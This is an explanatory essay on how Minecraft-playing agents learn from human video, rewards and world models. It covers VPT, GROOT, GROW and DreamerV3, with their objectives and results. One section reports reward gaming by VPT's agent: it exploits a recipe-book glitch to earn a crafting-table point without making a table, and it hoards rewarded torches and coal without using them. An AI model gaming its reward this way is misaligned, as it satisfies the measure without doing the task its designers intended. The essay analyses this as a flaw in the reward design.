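Online videos show people building, hunting, exploring and mining, usually without a label for what they are trying to do. A clone that predicted all of them perfectly would learn a blend:

π(a | h) = Σ_g P(g | h) π_g(a | h).

Here h is the history of observations and actions so far, g is a goal and π_g is how people with that goal play. P(g | h) is the probability that a player with this history has that goal.

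A player's earlier actions narrow the mix of goals that player might have. Suppose half of all players want wood and half want to hunt, and one player takes five actions that are each twice as likely for someone who wants wood. Each action doubles the odds that the player wants wood, so the probability rises from 50% to 67% after the first action, 89% after the third and 97% (odds of 32 to 1) after the fifth.

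When the clone plays, the actions in the history are its own. It draws its first action from the 50–50 blend. If that action suits wood-gathering, the probability that the goal is wood rises to 67%, so the next action is more likely to suit it too, and eventually one goal dominates. Over many runs, the clone behaves as if it had picked a recorded player at random for each run and imitated that player throughout. So a perfect clone would act as though it had a goal, but the goal would be random. If few of the recorded players were looking for a diamond, the clone would rarely look for one either.

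The clone also needs a history long enough to include evidence of its current goal, and VPT's covers about six seconds. If nothing on the screen shows what it was doing before that, its action probabilities drift back towards the mix of behaviour in its training data. For example, it might head for a tree, follow a passing pig and never return to the tree.

### When a clone's own actions mislead it

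Settling on a goal this way is harmless if the players differed only in what they wanted, but it causes errors if they knew something the clone doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a clone trained on the expert's choices learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize. When the clone has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*.

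Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates this expert treats its own pull as strong evidence that the lever is best, because an expert is six times as likely to pull a lever if it is the best one. A pull that pays nothing should cut the odds that the lever is best to a third. But the model also multiplies those odds by six because it pulled the lever, so they double even when it loses. In two of the three runs they printed, the model settled on a wrong lever, and in one of those it pulled the same bad lever 19 times out of 20.

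Leaving out the factor of six fixes the problem, because the model then learns only from the results of its actions. In all three runs with this correction, the model ended up mostly pulling the best lever.

Something similar could happen in Minecraft. A player might tunnel left because they saw iron there ten minutes ago. A clone that turns left by chance could keep digging as though the iron were there. The problem is smaller when the screen shows what the player knew, as when the ore is in view. But recordings alone cannot generally remove it, because they don't show what the player would have done after the clone's choice.

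### Errors that build up

A clone can also fail when no hidden knowledge is involved. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains *compounding errors*, in which a small mistake puts the clone in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a clone makes one ruinous mistake per 1,000 actions. It has a 38% chance of getting through the 970 or so actions a proficient player needs for a crafting table, but only about a four in 100 billion chance of getting through the 24,000 actions of a typical diamond run. An agent therefore can't rely on accuracy alone to complete a diamond run and must be able to recover from mistakes.

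Recordings of human play contain some recoveries from human mistakes, but fewer from mistakes peculiar to cloned agents, such as standing still for minutes. The 2010 paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks an expert what they would have done in the situations it reaches. Yue and colleagues used a version of this for their 3D games. A person watched the policy play, took over when it got stuck and handed back control once it was in a sensible position. The policy then trained on the person's actions, which made up less than 1% of the labelled data.

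Better prediction reduces compounding errors, because a clone that matched the expert exactly would make no extra mistakes. But Ortega and colleagues point out that delusions persist no matter how capable the model is or how much data it has.

*Causal confusion* means that a clone bases its actions on something that merely accompanies the expert's reasons. For example, a driving policy may learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, because the two nearly always occur together in the recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a clone more information can therefore make it perform worse. The copycat problem is a special case in which the misleading cue is the previous action.

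An agent trained by imitation can copy an action without learning the goal behind it. A player makes a crafting table because they need tools, but the agent might learn to make one whenever it has planks. VPT made surplus tables after fine-tuning on house-building, which would fit such a rule.

### Inferring a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the expert's goals by finding a reward under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. It then trains a policy to collect that reward. If the recordings show people walking to trees and chopping them, a clone learns to walk and chop. An inverse method might instead assign a reward to collecting wood, and an agent trained on that reward could learn to swim across a river to reach a tree even if no recorded player did so.

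Players' goals are hard to infer because many rewards fit the same recordings. The players may have valued wood or just being near trees. Causal confusion can also recur in the learned reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which a model learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of attempts. Even with many comparisons, the model could mistake what the reward depended on.

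The 2021 MineRL BASALT competition tested both approaches in Minecraft. It set four tasks that are hard to write a reward for: find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and photograph it, pen up a pair of animals, and build a house that matches its village. Human judges watched videos in pairs and chose the better attempt, and a rating system turned their choices into scores. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that an entry using inverse reinforcement learning came second with 0.61, while the organisers' behavioural clone scored −0.21.

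That gap is weak evidence for inferring rewards, because the runner-up also practised in the game and had a memory. The memory mattered a lot in the waterfall task because it let the agent stay near its waterfall and end the episode there, when it might otherwise have wandered off without a good picture. The third-placed team trained a reward model that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted one that learned only by imitation. The preferences behind the reward model came from simple rules, such as ranking human clips above the agent's, and real judgements might have worked better.

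### Cloned agents on tasks that people judge

The organisers of the 2022 competition supplied the VPT model and recordings of people doing the four tasks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores, averaged over the tasks.

| Entry | How it chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert humans | Ordinary play | 2.43 and 2.17 |
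| GoUp (1st) | Learned movement and object detection, with hand-written stages | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copied actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Cloning, with some hand-written switches between stages | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | VPT fine-tuned by cloning on the recordings | −0.32 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

The cloned baseline finished closer to the random agent than to either human. VPT already enabled the entries to navigate the world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions were coherent.

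The two teams that wrote rules by hand used them where a lasting goal would have helped. GoUp's program controlled when the agent stopped searching and started building. The voggite team hand-coded the change to a new stage after the agent poured out the water, when it should climb down the mountain to take a picture. This suggests that cloning taught agents the parts of a task more readily than the goal connecting them. But teams also had practical reasons to write rules, since each finalist's code had only four days to train on one graphics processor for all four tasks.

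UniTeam's result fits less well with the idea that good imitation requires goals. Its agent used VPT to find the recorded moment that most resembled the present one. It copied the expert's actions from there until the two scenes diverged or 128 steps had passed, then searched again. The agent had no explicit goal, yet it beat the fine-tuned clone and scored higher than any other entry at finding caves.

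The judges also answered detailed questions about each attempt. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as the humans, but was much worse than them at choosing a good location and taking a good photograph. No learned agent beat the humans on any question. These results are from 2022, and newer agents, including Mirror, have since attempted the same tasks.

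### Recovering goals from video

GROOT tests the first view more directly, because it has a separate place to store a goal. One network, the encoder, reads a whole clip of play and compresses it into a set of numbers, g. A policy then predicts each action from the frames so far and g. For each moment t in the clip, training minimises

−log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g) + λ D(q(g | o₁, …, o_T) ‖ p(g | o₁, …, oₜ)).

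The first term is the usual cloning loss. In the second, q is the encoder's estimate of g from the whole clip, p is an estimate from only the frames up to t, D measures the difference between them, and λ sets the term's weight. The second term discourages g from storing unpredictable details, such as the exact keypresses to come. Adding this term led GROOT to gather 1.5 times as much wood and twice as much seagrass, but barely improved its performance with a bow.

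A person gives GROOT a task by showing it a reference video. After training, clips of similar activities had similar values of g, even though no clip had a label. The values overlapped for some activities, such as chopping trees and harvesting crops, which both involve repeated attacks.

Cai and colleagues also tested GROOT on the last stage of the diamond task. They made one reference video of digging down and another of mining horizontally at the depth where diamonds lie. GROOT found diamonds in 16% of 25 attempts, while STEVE-1, an earlier instruction-following agent, found none because it could not stay at that depth. GROOT could keep up one kind of behaviour for thousands of actions, but people had supplied the plan. Its performance also depended on which videos they chose, perhaps because g did not always capture what a person would take the video to mean.

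The follow-up paper, *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), explains why. Many different versions of g achieve a similar training loss. At one extreme, g encodes only the sequence of actions, which the paper calls "mechanical imitation". If such an agent sees a video of someone walking forward to a diamond, it will walk forward too, even if there is lava in the way. At the other extreme, g carries no information and the policy ignores it. Good prediction on the training clips therefore doesn't ensure that g encodes what a person would recognise as a goal.

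GROOT-2 therefore labels some of the clips, for example with a sentence describing what the player is doing, and trains the encoder to produce matching values of g for a clip and its label. In Minecraft, about 35% of the data had labels. When hunting, the original GROOT tended to repeat the attack action, while GROOT-2 followed the animals. GROOT-2 succeeded on 48% of hunting tasks, compared with 28% for the original.

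The clearest result comes from an ablation on a simulated robot arm that had to push coloured blocks around as a reference video showed. With training on labels, the arm succeeded 76% of the time. Without it, success fell to 10%, because the arm traced the path from the video and ignored the blocks' colours and shapes. This is strong evidence that imitation can pass on movements without their purpose. In another test on the same task, which replaced the videos with instructions in the style of spoken language, labelling just a quarter of the recordings raised success from 10% to 65%.

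### What larger clones get better at

Yue and colleagues found that larger clones showed more "causal reasoning", meaning that they relied more on the screen and less on their own past actions. This is good evidence against one part of the second view, since scale seems to reduce one kind of causal confusion. But a policy can rely on the screen without having a goal, for example by attacking every tree in sight whether or not it needs wood.

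A maze in the shooting game Quake, where the player must press three red buttons to open a door, comes closer to testing for a goal. Without an instruction, the policies often missed at least one button. Yue and colleagues explain that skipping a button is only a slight departure from the expert's behaviour. If the three presses take half a second each in a minute of play, they make up 2.5% of the frames, and a clone can predict the other 97.5% perfectly and still never open the door. Cloning weights actions by how often they occur, so it gives the presses little weight even though the goal of opening the door depends on them.

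When the policies received the text "press the red button", their success rates rose substantially at all four model sizes, though each rate comes from only five runs. The policies had evidently already learned how to press the buttons, and the instruction made them do it more reliably. This is what we would expect if the policies had learned a blend of players' goals, because the instruction is evidence of what the player wants and so shifts the policy towards the behaviour of people with that goal. Instructions helped only when they were simple and similar to those in training, which another AI model had written by watching the recordings and guessing what the players were trying to do.

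## What did reinforcement learning add to Video PreTraining?

Like an instruction, a reward can shift a cloned policy towards behaviour it has already learned. A reward can also make the policy regularly do something it hardly ever did after cloning. The VPT foundation model never made a wooden pickaxe in 2,500 sessions of an hour each. After more cloning on early-game videos and then reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues' agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes and found a diamond in almost 20%.

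### What earned a reward

Baker and colleagues chose the diamond pickaxe as the target and based the reward on a list of everything it requires, down to logs. They added coal and torches, which help human players, and limited how many of each item would count toward the reward.

| Item | Number that counts | Points each | Most it can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Plank | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
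| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 of each | 1 | 4 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

Rewards are scaled so that twenty planks together earn no more than one crafting table. Otherwise, the agent might have concentrated on planks and neglected the table. An agent that collects every rewarded item before diamonds earns 24 points. Three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe bring the total to 40.

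### Four runs

Each run took about six days, during which an agent played about 1.4 million episodes. It used 80 GPUs and nearly 57,000 CPUs, most of which ran copies of the game. To save computing power, Baker and colleagues used the VPT model with 248 million parameters. They gave the network an extra output that learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less.

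| Starting point | KL penalty | Average reward | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost 0 | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Iron pickaxes, some diamonds, a few diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game model | No | 4 at most | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

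The wooden and stone items plus iron ore are worth 12 points, so a score of 13 fits an agent that obtains all of these and a little coal. This agent never learned to smelt the ore. An agent can't earn 25 points without diamonds, so one that averages 25 must sometimes collect them.

The early-game model differed from the foundation model only in its extra cloning. This had produced no new items before reinforcement learning, but it nearly doubled the final reward, probably by raising the odds of steps that were too rare to show up in tests. A step that an agent takes once in 10,000 episodes would probably not appear in a test of 2,500, but it would happen about 140 times in 1.4 million episodes, and the algorithm could strengthen it each time. Baker and colleagues suspect that the foundation model, even with the ore and a furnace, was too unlikely to smelt iron for the algorithm to strengthen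 that step in so many episodes.

A model that plays better before reinforcement learning does not always play better afterwards. The model fine-tuned on house-building could already make stone tools, and in a preliminary comparison its reward rose faster at first. But the early-game model did better after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. Baker and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Perhaps the house-builders, who worked mainly with wood, sand and dirt, rarely smelted anything, and training the model to imitate them weakened a skill it had learned from the online videos.

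### A penalty for losing human habits

*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills while a network learns new ones. The foundation model had trained on videos of players smelting iron, so it may have had some ability to smelt it too. But the agent gets no reward for this ability until it has ore, fuel and a furnace. Until then, each update that makes the agent better at chopping trees also changes weights it might need for smelting.

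Baker and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty to the training cost:

L = ρ KL(π_pt ‖ π_θ) = ρ Σₐ π_pt(a) log [π_pt(a) / π_θ(a)].

Here π_pt is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, π_θ is the policy being trained, and ρ sets the penalty's weight. The sum covers every action the agent could take at that moment.

Suppose the frozen policy, facing a furnace, opens it 30% of the time. If training lowers that to 10%, the penalty is 0.15 before weighting. At 1% the penalty is 0.78, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The agent can therefore change a habit with a fairly small penalty, but the penalty becomes very large if it loses the habit almost entirely.

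Early in training the agent rarely encounters a furnace, so its smelting skill is probably protected indirectly. Keeping its behaviour around trees close to human play limits how much the network changes overall, so the agent is more likely to retain what it learned about furnaces.

The KL penalty also replaces the entropy bonus. Until an agent discovers the next reward, it has no reward signal favouring one action over another. An entropy bonus would then push it towards pressing keys at random. The KL penalty pushes it towards what human players tend to do in that situation, such as walking into a cave, which is far more likely to lead somewhere new.

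In Baker and colleagues' trials, a high ρ held the agent too close to human play to pursue the reward properly, while a low ρ failed to protect its skills. They started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, lowering it to about 0.03. This kept the agent close to human play while it learned the early items and gave it more freedom later.

Without the penalty, the early-game model stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and collected only the four items it could already obtain before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the penalty mattered, but the learning rate also differed between the runs. At the standard rate, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues tried five rates and reported the best, about a seventh of the standard one. They suspect that the penalty also prevents drastic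 changes to the model early in training, when the reward estimates are still poor.

This run levelled off rather than just progressing slowly, which fits forgetting better than a lower learning rate. It also seems to have had no entropy bonus, so it does not show how a pretrained agent would do with one in place of the KL penalty.

### Against human players

| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
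| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The human figures count what players had obtained after ten minutes, the agent's time limit. But the players apparently had 20-minute sessions, so they had less reason to hurry. At the time, other agents using simplified controls had found diamonds in only about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes.

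Baker and colleagues trained each agent only once because of the cost. The gaps between the four runs are probably too large to be luck. The agent's lead over people in finding diamonds is much smaller than those gaps, and a second training run might not have shown it.

About four in five human players who found a diamond also made the diamond pickaxe within the ten minutes. The agent did so in only about one in eight of the episodes in which it found a diamond. It may often have run out of time, since it still needed two more diamonds and a crafting table. It also had few successes to learn from, whereas the players already knew what the diamonds were for.

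### What was the agent aiming at?

Baker and colleagues designed the reward so that an agent pursuing points would make a diamond pickaxe. To tell whether it was aiming at the points or the pickaxe, we can look for cases where the actions that earn the most points are not the ones that lead to a pickaxe.

Human players place torches to see underground and to keep monsters from appearing. The agent earned points just for having torches and rarely placed them. It also earned points for coal but rarely burned it in the furnace. This looks more like collecting rewarded items than preparing for a mining trip. However, the agent rarely collected spare logs, which also earned points. Three spare logs earned only 3/8 of a point, so collecting them may not have been worth the time.

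The agent's use of crafting tables looks more purposeful. The trained agent learned to return to tables it had placed earlier, even though abandoning the table and digging straight down would earn the next points sooner. *AI Finds A Way* attributes some of this kind of foresight to the human recordings, because people tend not to leave behind tools they will need. The later reward for a stone pickaxe also encourages returning to the table, so the behaviour could come from copying people, from the reward or from both.

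The recipe-book glitch is a clearer example of the agent earning points without getting closer to a pickaxe. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the game does not register a crafting event. Baker and colleagues' reward program still counted a crafting table, even though the agent had not made one and kept its wood.

This shortcut did not maximise the agent's score. A phantom table earns 1 point, while 20 of the 24 points available before diamonds depend on having a real one. But only one table per episode counts, so making a real table after the phantom brings no immediate reward, and the agent has to discover that it leads to a pickaxe. The agent had learned to get a quick point, which is different from having the score as a goal and planning how to raise it.

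The story of the glitch became public four years after the experiment, when *AI Finds A Way* included it among its newly collected anecdotes. Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so the source is close to the experiment, but the account gives no figures. A player's unconfirmed report on the bug tracker of Mojang, the game's developer, titled *You can duplicate items and create "ghost" items*, describes a similar fault in a test version, but nothing shows that it is the same one.

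The account also conflicts with the published results. It says the glitch was probably the main reason the run from the foundation model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues reported that this run obtained iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe and therefore a working crafting table. The anecdote may describe an earlier run, or a stage the agent later got past. The glitch is good evidence of a flaw in the reward, but it does not explain why the published run failed to smelt iron.

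*AI Finds A Way* reports that the run from the early-game model avoided this problem. The researchers attribute this to the model being more likely to craft a table properly. Once an agent regularly earns points for later items, it loses far more points than it gains by using the glitch.

A different reward could also make the glitch useless. In the Minecraft task in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), an agent earns 3 points for crafting a table and 3 more for opening it, out of 140 for everything up to an iron pickaxe. A phantom table would probably earn no points, because the agent did not craft it and cannot place it to open it.

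### Reinforcement learning after imitation in 2026

Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent for one long task. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve an agent that follows instructions for many short tasks, such as "mine gold ore". This agent is a seven-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text and operates the mouse and keyboard. It first learned by imitating about three million examples from the human recordings that Baker and colleagues had released. It then practised eight tasks, earning a reward of 1 for success and nothing for partial progress.

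Several copies of the agent attempt the same task. In a successful attempt of H steps, step t gets a credit of γ^(H−t), where γ is slightly below 1, so later steps get more credit. Every step of a failed attempt gets zero. Training makes an action more likely if its credit is above the average over all steps in these attempts.

| Kind of task | Tasks practised, before and after | Other tasks, before and after |
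|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 35% → 90% | 42% → 59% |
| Crafting and smelting | 10% → 93% | 21% → 68% |
| Combat | 45% → 85% | 20% → 48% |

The most important results are on the tasks the agent had not practised during reinforcement learning. After practising just four crafting and smelting tasks, it succeeded more than three times as often on the others. It had evidently become better at something the tasks share, such as finding a recipe and moving items into place.

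Wu and colleagues also tested whether the agent could find and approach a witch that started outside its field of view, and keep pursuing her as she moved away. The cloned policy never killed her, while the agent trained further with reinforcement learning killed her in 50% of attempts. This is a sign of persistence, but the task is much shorter than getting a diamond. The agent has no memory module, and Wu and colleagues say it mainly performs single tasks.

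The training objective in *GROW* has no KL penalty, unlike VPT's. The agent may not have needed one, because it already succeeded in 10% to 45% of attempts at the tasks it practised. It therefore earned rewards from the start, and its useful skills had less time to fade.

Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroHero*, found a similar improvement in Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A small network with 12.6 million parameters, trained to imitate a large language model's play, averaged 8.96 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. Reinforcement learning raised this to 18.48 after 50 million decisions and 19.19 after a billion. By 100 million decisions, the agent was collecting a diamond, one of the 22 achievements, in about 29% of episodes.

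After cloning, Sorokin and colleagues trained the agent with reward, but they also used a KL penalty to keep its written reasoning close to that of a frozen copy, and they periodically trained it on more of the expert's responses. They measured the combined effect of these two additions with a smaller agent that reads descriptions of the game. With reward alone, this agent averaged 14.3 achievements, already more than the 12 averaged by the language model it had learned from. The additions raised its average to 15.4.

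The additions made a larger difference to the agent's writing. The cloned agent never repeated the marker that introduces an action. After reinforcement learning with reward alone, the agent repeated it in 72% of its responses. With the additions, the figure was 3%, though that agent had trained for about half as long. In a household task where the agent asks a person for missing details, the same additions lowered success from 93% to 83%. Staying close to a teacher can thus also limit an agent's improvement, as Baker and colleagues found when they set ρ too high.

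## Does DreamerV3 show that no human prior is needed?

Baker and colleagues' agent needed behavior copied from people to earn its first rewards. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues first released in 2023 and published in Nature in 2025, found diamonds without it, so an agent does not have to learn from human play to get a diamond. The result does not show that an agent can do without human knowledge, because people chose which items earned points, reduced crafting to single commands and made blocks break faster.

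### A model of the game

DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks trained at the same time. The *world model* predicts what the agent will observe next, given its actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The *actor* is the policy, which picks the actions.

At each step t, the world model receives an observation xₜ, which combines a picture of 64 × 64 pixels with some numbers, such as how many of each item the agent holds. It compresses the observation into a short code zₜ and keeps a running memory hₜ:

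hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

The function f computes the new memory from the previous memory, code and action a. The encoder q then produces the new code from the memory and the observation, while the predictor p estimates that code from the memory alone. The sign ~ means the network draws a value at random from the probabilities it has calculated.

If the guesses are good, the model can run without the game by using its guess ẑ in place of the real code, taking in an action and guessing again. From the memory and the code, it also predicts the reward rₜ, whether the episode continues (cₜ = 1) or ends (cₜ = 0), and the observation. For instance, when the agent attacks a trunk, a good model predicts that the block will disappear and the number of logs will go up.

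Training minimises the sum over all steps of

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep,

where L_pred = −log p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − log p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

L_pred penalizes errors in predicting the observation, the reward and the end of the episode. L_dyn and L_rep both measure the KL divergence between the real code (q) and the guess (p). L_dyn changes the guess to match the code, and L_rep changes the code to make it easier to guess. A code that contained no information would be the easiest to guess, so L_rep gets only a tenth of L_dyn's weight. Both losses stop having any effect once the divergence is small enough, and training then concentrates on L_pred.

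### Practice on imagined play

The actor and critic learn by *imagination training*. The program picks a moment from the agent's own past play. From there, the actor repeatedly chooses an action and the world model predicts the result. Hafner and colleagues used sequences of 16 imagined states, or about 15 steps. At 20 steps a second, that is three quarters of a second of play, which is too short for most useful tasks in Minecraft.

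The critic makes up for this by estimating the reward that would follow after the sequence ends. The total for each imagined step is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁], with R_T = v_T at the last state T.

Here v is the critic's estimate, γ = 0.997 is the discount, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the total relies on later imagined steps instead of the critic's estimate for the next state.

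Suppose the agent is 100 steps from making an iron pickaxe and no other reward remains. An accurate critic assigns this situation a value of 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 0.74 points. An imagined sequence that brings the agent 15 steps closer ends at a value of 0.77, and one that takes it 15 steps further away ends at 0.71. The actor can therefore learn which sequence was better even though neither contains a reward.

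The critic learns to predict R, which includes its own estimates for later states. Once it gives a high value to standing at a crafting table with three iron ingots, it can learn to value the moments just before, then the ones before those. The critic also trains on real rewards from recorded play, in case the world model predicts them poorly.

The actor adjusts its action probabilities π to increase the sum over imagined steps of

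[(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)] log π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH(π).

The state sₜ is the memory and code together. An action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted. S is the typical spread of the totals. Dividing by it keeps large rewards from dominating, and dividing by at least 1 avoids magnifying random noise when rewards are rare. H is the entropy bonus, and its weight η is 0.0003.

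Even the critic gives little weight to distant rewards, because at this discount a reward one minute away keeps only 2.7% of its value. An agent that has just made a stone pickaxe therefore learns to seek iron because iron earns a point, while the diamond at the end of the chain has almost no influence on it yet.

Hafner said in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* that the world model gives the system "the ability to imagine the future". DreamerV3 does this only during training. During play, the actor picks each action without imagining what would follow, so DreamerV3 does not plan a route to the diamond.

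### Ten runs and a 0.4% success rate

In all ten of Hafner and colleagues' training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. But at the end of training, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

These figures are compatible because each run contained so many episodes. If an agent averaged one diamond per 1,000 episodes, it would have a 94% chance of finding at least one in 2,800 episodes, about the number of full half-hour episodes in 100 million steps. The perfect record across runs is good evidence that the method reliably discovers how to get a diamond, but weak evidence that a trained agent can reliably do it again.

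The agents were much better at the earlier steps. They averaged 9.1 of 12 points, two more than the best standard algorithm. That average is consistent with agents usually getting as far as iron ore and a furnace. Their success rates were still rising when training stopped.

The 2023 version was less reliable. Only 24 of its 40 runs found a diamond, in a total of 50 episodes, and the most successful agent found one six times. Hafner and colleagues then revised the networks and the training procedure and ran more copies of the game in parallel. They did not test which of these changes led to ten successes out of ten.

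Published figures for how long the agent played differ. At 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is 58 days, or about 1,400 hours, although the Nature paper gives "about 100 days". Hafner and colleagues report the earliest diamond at 30 million steps, or 17 days of play. Scientific American reported nine days of continuous play, which matches the time the computer took to train each agent.

### What the agent learns without reward

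Hafner and colleagues also tested which kind of prediction the agent depends on more. They trained one version whose world model did not learn its representation of the game from errors in predicting reward and value, and another whose world model did not learn it from errors in reconstructing observations. Averaged across 14 tasks, performance fell much more in the second version. Most earlier algorithms had relied mainly on reward and value to shape what their networks learned.

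This may be because pictures provide far more information than rewards. Each picture contains 12,288 colour values to predict, while an agent can earn at most 12 points for items in an entire Minecraft episode. Before it collects its first log, an agent that learns only from reward has almost nothing to learn from, but a world model can already learn what trees look like and how the view shifts when the agent turns.

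The agent therefore builds a kind of prior from its own experience, but this prior is about what happens when the agent does something, whereas the one VPT gets from human play is about what people tend to do, such as walk up to trees and hit them. Learning what a tree looks like gives DreamerV3 no reason to approach one. Until it earns points, little guides its exploration except the entropy bonus and a tiny reward or penalty for changes in health.

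The world model becomes more useful after a lucky success. Once the agent has got its first log, the program can generate many imagined continuations from the recorded moments before it, which gives the actor far more practice than the game itself provided. In tests on Crafter and a 3D maze task, Hafner and colleagues found that the agent needed less play when it trained more on each recorded step.

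The ablation is good evidence about the algorithm in general, but its result is an average over varied tasks, so it does not measure how much predicting observations helped DreamerV3 find diamonds.

### VPT and DreamerV3 side by side

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play in training | About 70,000 hours of online video, labelled with the help of 1,962 hours of recordings | None |
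| Crafting | Dragging items in menus | One command per item, near a crafting table or furnace where needed |
| Breaking a log | 60 attacks in a row | A few steps at most, with the game's block-breaking speed set to 100 times normal |
| Choices at each step | 121 mouse movements and thousands of key combinations | One of 25 actions |
| What the agent receives | The picture on the screen | A small picture, counts of over 400 items, the highest count of each so far, the item in hand, health, hunger and breath |
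| Rewards | Weighted points for items up to a diamond pickaxe, with several copies of some items counting | 1 point for the first of each of 12 items, and 0.01 for each heart lost (minus) or regained (plus) |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes, ending at death |
| Practice in the game | About 233,000 hours | About 1,400 hours |
| Hardware | 720 GPUs for 9 days to train the largest foundation model; 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for about 6 days of reinforcement learning | One GPU for 9 days, with 64 copies of the game running on other machines |
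| Diamonds | Almost 20% of episodes | 0.4% of episodes at the end of training; at least one diamond in all ten runs |

DreamerV3 practised for less than a hundredth as long as VPT, but VPT found diamonds about 50 times as often, in episodes a third as long. Neither comparison fairly measures the learning method, because nearly everything else in the table also differs between the two.

Hafner and colleagues compare their one GPU with the 720 that Baker and colleagues used. Baker and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on those 720 GPUs, but their agent that found diamonds started from a smaller model. DreamerV3 still used far less compute, at nine GPU-days compared with about 480 for VPT's reinforcement learning alone. The 2023 version of the DreamerV3 paper also gives VPT's success rate for diamonds as 2.5%, but that is its rate for diamond *pickaxes*.

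The two results are compatible because the agents used different controls. Baker and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from scratch could not reliably collect logs on the native interface. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 needs no human recordings when it has simplified controls, which never required it to hold down the attack button for 60 steps. Baker and colleagues did not test those controls.

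The most informative missing experiment would be to run DreamerV3 on the native interface. Hafner and colleagues argue that it would fail to break even its first block. They estimate that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would break a wooden block with probability (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. This assumes that breaking the block takes 400 steps, whereas Baker and colleagues give 60 for a log. With 60 steps the probability is about 10⁻⁸⁴, so random exploration would still practically never succeed.

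However, part of this difficulty comes from the 25-action design. On VPT's controls, attacking is a separate button that a random policy presses half the time, so the chance of 60 attacks in a row is about 10⁻¹⁸. DreamerV3 can choose only one of its 25 actions at a time, so a random policy attacks far less often. A world model would not help at this stage, because its training data would include no play in which a trunk breaks.

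Speeding up block breaking makes a random agent much more likely to break a log. If a log takes three attacks, a random agent facing a tree will break it after about 14 minutes on average. With 64 copies of the game running, the first log would come quickly.

### Is this "from scratch"?

Hafner and colleagues call the result "from scratch" because the agent starts with random weights and learns only from its own play. They developed the algorithm on other tasks and kept its default settings when they applied it to Minecraft. Hafner told Scientific American that the diamond test was an afterthought. He and his colleagues also argue that the faster block breaking leaves the important difficulties in place, because learning to hold down a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge.

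The best evidence for DreamerV3 is that PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA never found a diamond with the same rewards and the same easy controls. This human help was therefore not enough by itself, at least within 100 million steps. The comparison favours DreamerV3 less if the limit is computing time, because PPO can run about ten times as fast and could train for more steps.

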